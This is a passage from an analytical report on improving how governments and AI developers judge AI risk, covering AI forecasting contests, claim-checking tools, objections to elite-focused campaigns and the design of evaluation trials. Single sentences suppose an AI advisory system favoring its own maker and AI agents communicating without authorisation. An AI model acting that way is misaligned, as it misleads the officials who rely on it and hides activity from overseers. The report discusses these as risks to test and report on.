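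The best-known claim that a game changed policy comes from nuclear planning. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken writes that American officials gave up several dangerous ideas after Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game in which limited nuclear strikes grew into a general war. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, took part himself. His participation may matter more than the game's format, because he could act on what he learned.

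### Forecasts from machines

Officials can now get forecasts from AI systems in minutes, at a small fraction of the cost of a human team. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led the best language models by a modest margin on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. By July 2026, the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the lead had gone. In September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines.

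Direct contests between people and bots show how quickly this happened. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so a government that averaged every available system would lose most of the benefit.

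Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity between human and machine forecasters on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the machines keep improving. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far skew towards the shortest time horizons. Both points are fair. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on the test, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market prices supplied with some of the questions, so an official could have done as well on those questions by copying the price.

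The live contests provide part of the answer because people and bots forecast the same new questions at the same time. They are better evidence than studies that ask a model about past events. *AI Forecasting in 2026* questions the reliability of those studies because information about the outcome can leak into the model's data. Bots have probably caught up with very good human forecasters on short-range questions about public events.

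Policy usually depends on conditional questions about what would happen if a government acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the piece thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best humans.

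Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the future is equally likely to be dangerous or calm, and that governments would pause AI development in 80% of dangerous futures and 10% of calm ones. Suppose also that a pause halves the chance of catastrophe, from 20% to 10% in a dangerous future and from 1% to 0.5% in a calm one. An accurate forecaster would still put the chance of catastrophe at 8.9% if there is a pause and 4.5% if there isn't, because pauses mostly happen in dangerous futures. An official who compared the two numbers would conclude that pausing doubles the risk.

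She would need to ask what would happen if the government paused for some unrelated reason. No outcome could fully settle that question, because only one of the two futures, with or without a pause, will occur. There is no public evidence that a government or frontier developer has changed a decision about AI risk because of an AI forecast. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that getting people to use good forecasts may prove harder than producing them. The experience of the two government platforms supports this view.

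### Tools that check claims

Other AI tools check what people have already said. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five such tools, including software that traces a claim to its source or scores public figures on their past predictions. One of the five is already in partial use on the social network X, where bots write "community notes" that correct or add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if readers who usually disagree find it helpful.

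This approval step limits how much the tool can help with AI risk. Readers on both sides might accept a note explaining that a developer had switched off a model's safeguards during a test, but they would be unlikely to agree on one about the chance of extinction. The notes could therefore correct factual mistakes like those García Martínez noticed among British politicians, without resolving the larger dispute.

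An accurate fact-checker doesn't always make its users more accurate. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which people saw news headlines with ChatGPT's verdicts. ChatGPT correctly identified most of the false headlines, but on average readers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labelled them false, and believed false ones more when its verdict was uncertain. Current models make fewer such errors, but readers may still misread uncertain answers.

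An AI system that officials consult about AI policy may also favor the company that built it, which has a stake in the answer. Forethought suggests a "flip test", in which a tester asks the same question twice, changing only the name of the company involved, and checks whether the system treats its maker more favorably. A government could run this test at very little cost before letting officials use any model for advice on regulation.

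Most of these tools face bigger obstacles than cost. Forethought estimates that checking a social media post would cost between one and ten cents, and it expects winning adoption and trust to be harder than covering that cost. Finnveden's earlier essay for Forethought suggests getting around this by introducing a method before anyone knows what results it will give. People tend to assume that a fair method will support their views, and they lose interest once it doesn't. For example, a ministry and a developer that disagree about a safeguard could agree now on the forecasters, the questions and the scoring, and find out later which of them was wrong.

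## What are the objections to concentrating on a few institutions?

### Better judgement and bad aims

Most methods that improve forecasts and decisions would help any institution that used them, including a harmful one. Lizka V (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, described this problem while she was a visiting fellow at the research group Rethink Priorities. She treats an institution's benefit to the world as roughly:

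value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value alignment is how well the institution's aims fit the general good, and it is negative if achieving those aims would do harm. Decision quality is how effectively the institution pursues its aims. The other factors include the institution's power.

Suppose a health ministry has an alignment of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and training raises its decision quality from 4 to 6. Its benefit, which is alignment multiplied by decision quality, rises from 2 to 3. At a company with an alignment of −0.5, the same training lowers the benefit from −2 to −3. A few harmful institutions can outweigh many good ones. If eight ministries and two such companies adopt the training, and each company has five times a ministry's power, the ministries add 8 units of benefit and the companies subtract 10.

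Lizka V considered the reply that most institutions exist to benefit somebody and few set out to harm anyone, so better decisions could do good on average. She found this plausible, but thought a few very harmful institutions might still make the overall effect bad. She was more sceptical that well-meaning institutions would adopt better tools first, because she knew of efficient institutions that did great harm and well-meaning ones that were slow to change. She advised choosing institutions by their aims, improving their aims along with their decisions, or building tools that are easier to use for good than for harm. The Effective Institutions Project also warns about helping an institution succeed at something harmful.

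This is a serious objection to general training in forecasting. It has less force against correcting an institution's belief about a danger it shares with everyone else, because the correction can change what even a selfish institution wants to do. Suppose a company that cares only about itself would gain 10 units by releasing a model and lose 100 in a catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, it expects a release to be worth 10 − 2 = 8 units, so it goes ahead. If it learns that the chance is really 20%, it expects 10 − 20 = −10 units and holds the model back, which makes everyone safer even though the company is still selfish.

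The reply fails if the company would bear too little of the loss. At a true risk of 5%, it would still expect to gain 5 units and would release the model, even if the public stood to lose thousands of times as much. A more accurate estimate could even do harm, because a company that wrongly put the risk at 15% would hold the model back, then release it after correcting the estimate to 5%. Better beliefs make a selfish institution safer only when it has underestimated the risk by enough to affect its decision and would itself bear enough of the loss.

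### Warnings that advertise the prize

People who hear that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also hear how powerful it could be, and some may decide to build it before anyone else does.

OpenAI is the usual example. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI in December. In 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against the company, Musk testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). He said he had wanted a non-profit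 "counterpoint" to Google.

Anthropic's history is similar. Dario Amodei led a safety team at OpenAI (Mint, *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*) before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the work on existential risk, led its first large investment round. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 but did not release it until 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. It said it waited because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. By late 2026 it had the leading public model.

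Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) quotes the judge in his lawsuit, who remarked that Musk, "despite these risks", was building a company in the same field.

Concern about AI risk therefore very probably contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much harder to tell whether it brought dangerous AI closer. Google had already bought DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. ChatGPT clearly made Google hurry, but another company might have released something similar a year or two later. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports that Musk told the court OpenAI would not exist without him. Even if he is right, the technology might have developed just as fast without OpenAI.

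Motives are also hard to establish from a lawsuit with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit company and left when he couldn't have full control. The judge eventually barred further talk of existential risk. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about promises to run OpenAI as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle why its founders started it. Altman's email is better evidence because he wrote it long before the dispute, though he was also trying to interest Musk, who was rich and known to worry about AI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, though he may have meant it partly as a joke at a critic's expense.

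An older case has the same ambiguity. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American government began researching uranium, and Szilard later petitioned against using the resulting bomb on Japan. But the government spent little until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, so it might have built one without Szilard's warning.

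A campaign that warns powerful people about AI risk could lead one of them to found an AI company, even if that reaction is rare. Suppose a campaign briefs 50 people who have the money or skill to start an AI developer, and each has a 2% chance of starting one in response. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An additional careless developer could undo much of what the campaign had achieved with the other 49 people.

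The best reply is that another warning is unlikely to alert investors to an opportunity they have missed, since they already value the leading AI developers at around a trillion dollars. The danger may be greater with governments. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence. It cited competition with China, and warnings about extinction may not have influenced it. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court in Musk's case that the first company to develop such AI would have a very big advantage, and that the race itself was a threat. A defence official who remembered only the advantage might well decide to speed up development.

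A briefer can reduce this danger by choosing what to explain and to whom. Details of how a safeguard failed are useful to a regulator but do little to help someone win a race. A regulator also can't respond to a briefing by building a frontier model.

### Charges of capture

People who advise the powerful in private are easy to accuse of serving a hidden interest. Bordelon raised this concern in 2023 about the Horizon fellows Open Philanthropy was funding in Washington. The critics he quoted thought talk of extinction distracted from present harms such as discrimination, and that licensing rules would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

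That December, Bordelon reported in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* that the RAND Corporation, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. This is one of the clearest known cases of targeted advice reaching a government decision, and it was also among the easiest to attack. Trump later revoked the order, but he would very likely have done so whoever had funded RAND, because the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it for holding back innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas".

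In October 2025, the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published an essay about his fear of advanced AI. Sacks said the company was damaging start-ups by encouraging states to regulate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it had supported a California law that exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's motives were, because a company could support the law out of sincere fear of AI or to look responsible.

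Critics of Anthropic can also point to its political spending. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz.

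According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. It backed many candidates in safe seats, which raised its success rate.

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that a committee in Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against him in the Democratic primary. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million to support him, and he lost 39% to 35%. His side spent more, so the industry's money can't fully explain his defeat.

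The defeat also hurt the winners. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Leading the Future also couldn't rely on the politicians it had helped. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

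Targeting elites probably did not cause this spending. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group, spent $166 million in the same elections, though no campaign about extinction had provoked it. Companies often spend heavily to stop rules that would cost them money, and they would probably have done the same if a mass movement had demanded those rules. The elections are good evidence that regulation provokes a backlash, but much weaker evidence on whether narrow campaigns provoke more of it than broad ones.

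Narrow campaigns make it easier to believe the accusation that a small group with shared funders and similar opinions has bought influence over the government. That accusation would be especially damaging if concern about AI risk became associated with one party. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reports on an October 2026 poll. In that poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. That 16-point gap is much smaller than the 30-point gap on whether AI is likely to increase economic inequality, so extinction risk is not yet a strongly partisan question in the United States.

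Advisers could protect themselves by naming their funders, publishing what they tell officials and inviting a sceptic to their briefings. Briefing both parties is especially important in the United States, where most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and are far easier to block than to pass.

### When the people who listened leave

Much of what a briefing achieves lasts only as long as the person who heard it stays in the job. The Conservative Environment Network (CEN), a caucus that asks Conservative politicians to support environmental principles, had over 130 MPs at its peak. By lgonza's count this was about 37% of the parliamentary party. After the general election of July 2024 it had 49. (lgonza also gives a current membership of 80 without explaining the difference.)

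The network's 62% fall was in line with the collapse of the whole party. ElectionGuide (2024) records that the Conservatives won 121 seats, 244 fewer than before, a fall of 67%. CEN's 49 MPs made up 40% of the smaller party, so its share had held steady or risen slightly. Corporate Knights' *More than 60% of anti-green Conservative MPs lost seats in U.K. election* reports that the rival Net Zero Scrutiny Group lost 24 of its 37 MPs, or 65%. If CEN made a mistake, it was having all its supporters in a single party.

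CEN lost an important argument in September 2023, before it lost its members, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years. Hall (2024), in *This election confirmed the limited rewards of rowing back on net zero*, traces the decision to a surprise by-election win that had persuaded the party that opposing green policies would win votes. Hall directs CEN and has an interest in calling this a misjudgement, but his account suggests that a leader could ignore a very large caucus when he thought an election depended on it. This weakness is more basic than turnover, because CEN's members were all still in Parliament.

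ControlAI's British campaign has supporters in several parties, which should protect it from the defeat of any one party, but it would still lose many supporters in an election like the one in 2024. Cracknell calculates in *What do we know about the 2024 cohort of MPs?* that 335 of the 650 people elected (52%) had never been MPs before, which was a record. If the next election replaced MPs at the same rate, ControlAI would lose about 24 of its roughly 46 signatories in the Commons. At its recent rate of recruiting about 35 MPs a year, it could replace them in around eight months. Its signatories in the House of Lords don't face elections.

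Turnover can also bring in people who are easier to convince. *New parliament considerably 'greener' than its predecessor, MP survey suggests* (2024) describes the Parliament elected with a large Labour majority. That election cut CEN's membership by more than half, but it may have helped the environmental cause. People who leave a company can take their concerns with them, as Amodei did when he left OpenAI.

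Civil servants and company staff leave more gradually, but their departures still limit what a training programme can achieve. Suppose a programme trains 20 officials a year, and each year a fifth of those it has trained leave government. The number still in government will level off at 100, when 20 leave each year and 20 finish the course. Persuading officials to stay twice as long would raise that ceiling to 200, as would doubling the number of places.

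The Effective Institutions Project asks reformers to estimate how long a change will last, and expects reversals to be more common where rival factions are struggling for control. A campaign can protect its gains from staff turnover by making what officials have learned into a routine that their successors inherit. For example, a rule that on-call staff must report unauthorised communication between AI agents will apply to people who never attended a briefing. But a new leader can quickly cancel a rule, so this works better for uncontroversial procedures than for those the next government has promised to repeal.

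### Would voters be a better audience?

CEN's experience suggests that politicians pay closer attention to voters than to a caucus. A campaign could therefore try to change what voters want, or tell politicians what voters already want.

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested the cheaper option in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed voters across New Mexico before the state's legislature met in 2008 to decide how to use a budget surplus. They then gave 35 of the 70 members of the lower house, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

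This was a single vote on a fairly new question, and legislators may have had little other information about what voters thought. A larger test was much less successful. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 state legislators an online summary of their constituents' views. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better than the others at judging their constituents' opinions. The outcomes may differ because Butler and Nickerson's legislators received a result about a bill they were about to vote on.

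American voters already seem to want more caution than Congress has shown. UA.News reports a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. In The Pulse of NH's poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. If most voters already favor caution, persuading more of them may achieve less than making sure their representatives know their views. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be far more frightened of voters than of the industry's money.

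But public concern about AI doesn't mean that people's beliefs about it are accurate. A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, but the pollsters didn't ask for a probability, so nobody can compare these answers with those of forecasters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not their most important issue. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. A politician who wants to please these voters can oppose a data centre without doing anything about how developers test their models.

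Public campaigns are also expensive for each politician they win over. ControlAI's five to ten signatures from constituents' emails took its British subscribers more than 10,000 messages, or about 1,000 to 2,000 for each signature. Greenpeace's Climate Vote had 2,500 trained volunteers and knocked on 50,000 doors before the 2024 election, but it produced only about 10,000 emails to candidates. (The comparison is a little unfair, since a subscriber's email takes up almost no staff time and a briefing can take up an afternoon.)

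lgonza concludes that direct briefings are an efficient way to recruit politicians but may not be the best way to change the law. Of the campaigns in that comparison, the two that contributed most to a major change, on climate law and the EU referendum, also had many supporters outside Parliament. Both of them had a specific demand as well. Friends of the Earth's letter-writers were asking for a particular bill, and somebody had to know enough about climate policy to say what should be in it. For AI, a few well-informed officials could do that work while public pressure gave them a reason to finish it.

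### One contact or several

Whether a campaign needs many contacts also depends on how beliefs spread between people. One reason to target well-connected people is that they can pass on what they learn. However, *Just a Few Seeds More* (Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi, 2018) finds that telling a slightly larger group chosen at random often spreads news further than telling only the best-placed people. This result comes from models in which a person can pick up news from a single contact.

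Suppose 60% of an organisation's staff belong to a connected core, and news that reaches any member of the core eventually reaches the rest of it. A perfectly chosen first contact is certain to be in the core, while a random one has a 60% chance. With five random contacts, the chance that at least one is in the core is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If finding the perfect contact would take more work than four extra briefings, a campaign would do better to brief five people chosen at random from the staff directory.

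However, people often need to hear from several others before they act. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Damon Centola placed 1,528 volunteers in online health communities, where each received a message when one of their assigned "health buddies" joined a new forum. In some communities the links were random, while in others a person's buddies tended to be buddies with each other. On average, 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered communities and 38% in the random ones, and membership spread about four times as fast in the clustered communities. Random links carry news to distant parts of a network more quickly, but clustered links give the same person several reminders.

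Lori Beaman and colleagues found something similar for a bigger step than joining a free website in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021). They trained selected farmers in 200 villages in Malawi to use a new planting method. Most of the other farmers had to learn about it from more than one person before they tried it.

Facts about AI, such as how often a safeguard failed in testing, can probably spread from a single contact, as news does. Officials probably need to hear the claim that AI could cause human extinction from several trusted contacts before they repeat it, since an official who repeats it alone may look foolish. ControlAI reported recruiting supporters faster after the first 40 or 50, which fits this pattern, but introductions from those supporters would explain it equally well.

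Suppose a campaign can give 20 briefings in a government whose offices each have 20 staff. If hearing the argument from one colleague is enough to convince people, the campaign should brief one person in each of 20 offices, who could then inform all 400 staff. If people need to hear it from two colleagues, briefing one person per office would convince nobody else. The campaign should then brief two people in each of ten offices, which could win over 200. For a more controversial claim, which people may need to hear from more than one colleague, it should choose fewer offices and win over more than one person in each.

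How a belief spreads hardly matters when one person can make the decision. An engineer with the authority to stop a dangerous test doesn't need to convince any colleagues, so a campaign should brief that engineer first. A new law needs a majority, and an international agreement needs several governments, so a campaign for either has to convince many people who will never meet its staff.

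## How could one tell whether an intervention improved beliefs and decisions?

Only a handful of frontier developers exist, so a researcher who wants to know why one of them changed course has to trace the causes of that particular decision. Evaluators can test interventions more directly in governments, where a parliament has hundreds of members and a civil service has thousands of teams. They can brief some members or teams and compare them with others who weren't briefed. The two groups must be similar enough for the comparison to show what would have happened without the briefing, and evaluators need a measure of belief that a persuasive speaker can't easily inflate.

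### Measures of belief, from weakest to strongest

Attendance is the easiest thing to count, but it measures only whether people came. An organiser can raise it without improving anyone's beliefs or decisions by offering lunch, inviting people who already agree, or counting an assistant who came in place of a minister.

Stated concern at least describes a belief. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson reports that short explanations raised concern about AI risk and support for regulation in a pilot with 100 people. He wants to build a mass movement, so he counts both changes as success. Neither change shows that the participants' views became more accurate, and some participants may have reported more concern because they guessed what he hoped for.

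Scoring people against an answer key can have the same weakness. In 2026, MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, asked applicants to rank the risks from AI. According to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants received up to 100 points depending on how closely their ranking matched a reference order. This may help MATS find people who share its priorities, but if the reference order is wrong, an applicant who ranks the risks correctly will lose points.

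Factual knowledge is a better measure because the questions have known answers. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, gave people validated questionnaires on AI before and after an online course. But only 169 of the 343 people who registered finished the course, and those who dropped out may have learned less. Teachers can also game a knowledge test by drilling the answers or by choosing facts that all support one side. For example, if an official's briefers wrote the test, she could get full marks by listing ten failed safeguards and no successful ones. Someone outside the programme should write the questions and include facts that each side finds awkward.

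Short-range forecasts test whether people can use what they know. An organiser can inflate the scores by asking easy questions. Participants can copy a market price or ask an AI system, so they should forecast in a supervised session. Luck is harder to deal with. If a course moves people from 50% to 70% on questions where 70% is the right probability, their expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. But each question scores either 0.09 or 0.49, and over 20 questions luck typically shifts the average by about 0.04, as much as the improvement.

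Recruiting more officials wouldn't solve this, because their answers would all be judged against the same 20 outcomes. The evaluators would need about 84 unrelated questions for the improvement to be twice the typical effect of luck. They could divide the questions up so that each official answers about ten, since no busy official will answer all 84.

The most demanding measure is whether people can say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and then change them when it arrives. Suppose an official puts the chance of some AI accident at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a forthcoming test will break a certain safeguard, and says a break would raise her estimate to 24%. To be consistent, she must expect her estimate to fall to 4% if the safeguard holds, because 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 10. If she says it would stay at 10%, evaluators can point out the contradiction immediately.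 Once the result is known, they can ask for her estimate again and check whether it changed as she said it would.

She could game this measure by naming an event that will almost certainly never happen, or one that would barely change her view. Rosenberg and colleagues' method of judging cruxes would give either event a low score. But a perfectly consistent person can still be wrong about the world, so evaluators should use this measure alongside forecasts.

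### Persuasion or learning?

A rise in concern can be weak evidence that an intervention improved beliefs or decisions, as a Harvard book event in March 2026 shows. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of roughly 180 attendees answered the same survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

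The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose only from about 50% to 57%, because most people didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

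Kestin and Soares interpret these changes as belief updates, partly because people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But a listener who was simply won over by a good speaker would feel more confident too. Newcomers had the most to learn and were probably also the easiest to sway. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer right after the talk, as the paper acknowledges.

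Even a perfect comparison group would not solve the main problem, which is that an advocate who misled an audience could produce the same survey results as a teacher who informed it.

### Evidence in both directions

Evaluators can test how people respond to evidence without knowing the true risk. Suppose they tell participants that a safeguard is equally likely to be strong, blocking 90% of attacks, or weak, blocking 60%. They then tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that the safeguard blocked seven out of ten attacks, and the other half that it blocked nine. By Bayes' rule, the first group should raise their estimate of the chance that the safeguard is weak from 50% to 79%, and the second group should lower theirs to 9%.

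Suppose the graduates of one course answer 75% after the bad results and 15% after the good ones, while the graduates of another answer 85% and 45%. If everyone had seen the bad results, the two courses would look about equally good. But after the good results, the second course's graduates are still worried about a safeguard that is probably fine. Graduates of a course that made people complacent would show the opposite pattern, worrying too little after the bad results. Evaluators should also give the exercise to people who took neither course, since many would do reasonably well without training.

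Someone may reason well about an invented safeguard and still dismiss real results that contradict her side's views, so the evaluators should repeat the test with real evidence. They could ask an expert worried about AI risk and a sceptical one to agree on two reports that are about equally informative, one on a safeguard that failed and one on a safeguard that worked. They could then give some participants the first report and others the second. Everyone should receive the other report afterwards, so that nobody returns to work having seen only half the evidence.

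With real evidence, the direction of a change in belief is much easier to judge than its size. Besides the Brazilian officials who ignored the study result they saw, Hjort and colleagues found that 15% moved away from it and 13% overshot it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the average movement was too large or too small, because they hadn't asked how certain the officials were or told them how precise the studies were. Officials also had to answer in fairly large steps, so rounding may explain why some seemed to ignore the result or overreact to it. A test of beliefs about AI should ask for a range as well as a best guess, and allow finer answers.

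### Choosing a comparison group

The cleanest design is to brief a randomly chosen half of the offices and compare them with the rest. Evaluators randomize offices instead of individuals because people who work together share what they learn. The comparison assumes that briefing one office has no effect on another. If briefed staff talk to colleagues in other offices, both groups may improve, and the difference between them will understate the briefing's effect.

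Small teams can't brief every office at once, so they can brief them in random order and compare the offices already briefed with those still waiting. García Martínez held about eight meetings a month in the UK. At that pace, 325 briefings would take more than three years, and choosing the order by lottery would add almost no work. This staggered design assumes that offices don't behave differently because they know a briefing is coming. Talk between colleagues makes the comparison less reliable over time, because the last offices waiting have many colleagues who have already heard the argument. The comparison group also disappears once every office has been briefed.

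Researchers can't force politicians to attend a session, so Hjort and colleagues randomised invitations. Evaluators using this design compare everyone they invited, including those who stayed away, with everyone they didn't invite. They then divide the difference in outcomes by the share of invitees who attended. If invited offices are 4 percentage points more likely to act and 40% of them attended, the estimated effect on those that attended is 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 percentage points.

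The division is valid only if an invitation has no effect on people who don't attend. Suppose a quarter of the 4-point rise came from invited people who skipped the session but heard about it from a colleague. The effect on those who attended would be 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 points, so the usual calculation would be too high. If people who weren't invited also hear about the session from colleagues, that makes the estimate too low.

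If an organisation has already chosen whom to brief, evaluators can compare those people with similar people who weren't briefed. This matched comparison assumes that the evaluators have accounted for every difference that matters, which is hard to believe when one group chose to come. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed two groups in the effective altruism movement, people who went to a conference in Australia and people who didn't, before the event and six months later. They compared how much each group changed, so that any constant difference between the groups would cancel out. They found no credible effect across 20 measures, including the priority people gave to AI risk.

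Fodor and Tidmarsh had helped organise the conference, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But attendees started with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, against 4.9 for non-attendees, so the two groups might have changed differently even without the conference. Attendees may have passed on what they learned to friends in the other group, which would have made the groups more alike. The study was also small, with groups of 40 and 38. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a modest change, and that an 80% chance would take about 200 people in each group.

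Evaluators can measure whether briefed members pass the message to colleagues if they plan for it. They could randomly assign parliamentary committees to have either most of their members briefed or none. If the unbriefed members of the heavily briefed committees also change, their colleagues have probably passed the message on. This design would suit ControlAI, which wanted its message to spread. García Martínez says that supporters' public statements brought in people the campaign had never contacted, and a trial that left those people out would miss part of the campaign's effect.

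### A trial with 650 MPs

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a briefing makes MPs more likely to ask a minister a written question about how AI developers test their models. Without a briefing, 5% of MPs would ask one within a year. The evaluators assign 325 MPs to a briefing and 325 to a comparison group.

By convention, a trial should have no more than a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (its significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting the effect it is looking for (its power). The number of MPs needed in each group is approximately:

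(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of MPs who would act without and with a briefing. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The House of Commons has 650 MPs, which limits the size of the trial. Detecting a rise from 5% to 11% requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0036, or about 317 MPs per group, for a total of 634. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 432 per group, for a total of 864.

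So a briefing could double the share of MPs who act and the trial might well miss it. The table shows what happens when some MPs refuse to come or when the message spreads. The 38% attendance rate is from Brazil, and the example assumes that MPs who refuse would have been as likely to act as those who attend.

| Situation | Share acting in comparison group | Share acting in briefed or invited group | Chance of detecting the difference with 650 MPs | MPs needed for an 80% chance |
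|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone attends and nobody passes it on | 5% | 11% | 81% | 634 |
| The same, with a smaller effect | 5% | 10% | 68% | 864 |
| Only 38% of those invited attend | 5% | 7.3% | 23% | About 3,500 |
| A third of the effect reaches the comparison group | 7% | 11% | 43% | About 1,600 |

Refusals weaken the test most, because the 62% who decline the briefing dilute its average effect. The briefing still raises the rate from 5% to 11% among those who attend, but it would have to raise their rate to about 21% for the test to detect the effect reliably.

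The evaluators could partly solve this by asking MPs whether they would accept a briefing, and only then deciding who gets one first. If 38% said yes, each group would have about 124 willing MPs, and the trial could detect a rise from 5% to about 16%. This is still a very large effect, and the result would apply only to MPs who were willing to be briefed.

Spillover creates a different problem by hiding some of a campaign's effect. In the last row of the table, the campaign has done more good than in the first because it has also influenced 2% of the MPs it didn't brief. But the measured effect falls from 6 points to 4, and the result would probably not be statistically significant.

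Given these numbers, there is reason to measure something that varies among all participants, such as a test score, as well as an action that few people take. With 325 people in each group, a trial could detect a difference in scores of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). MPs are unlikely to take a test, but officials on a training course might.

### What AI safety programmes have measured

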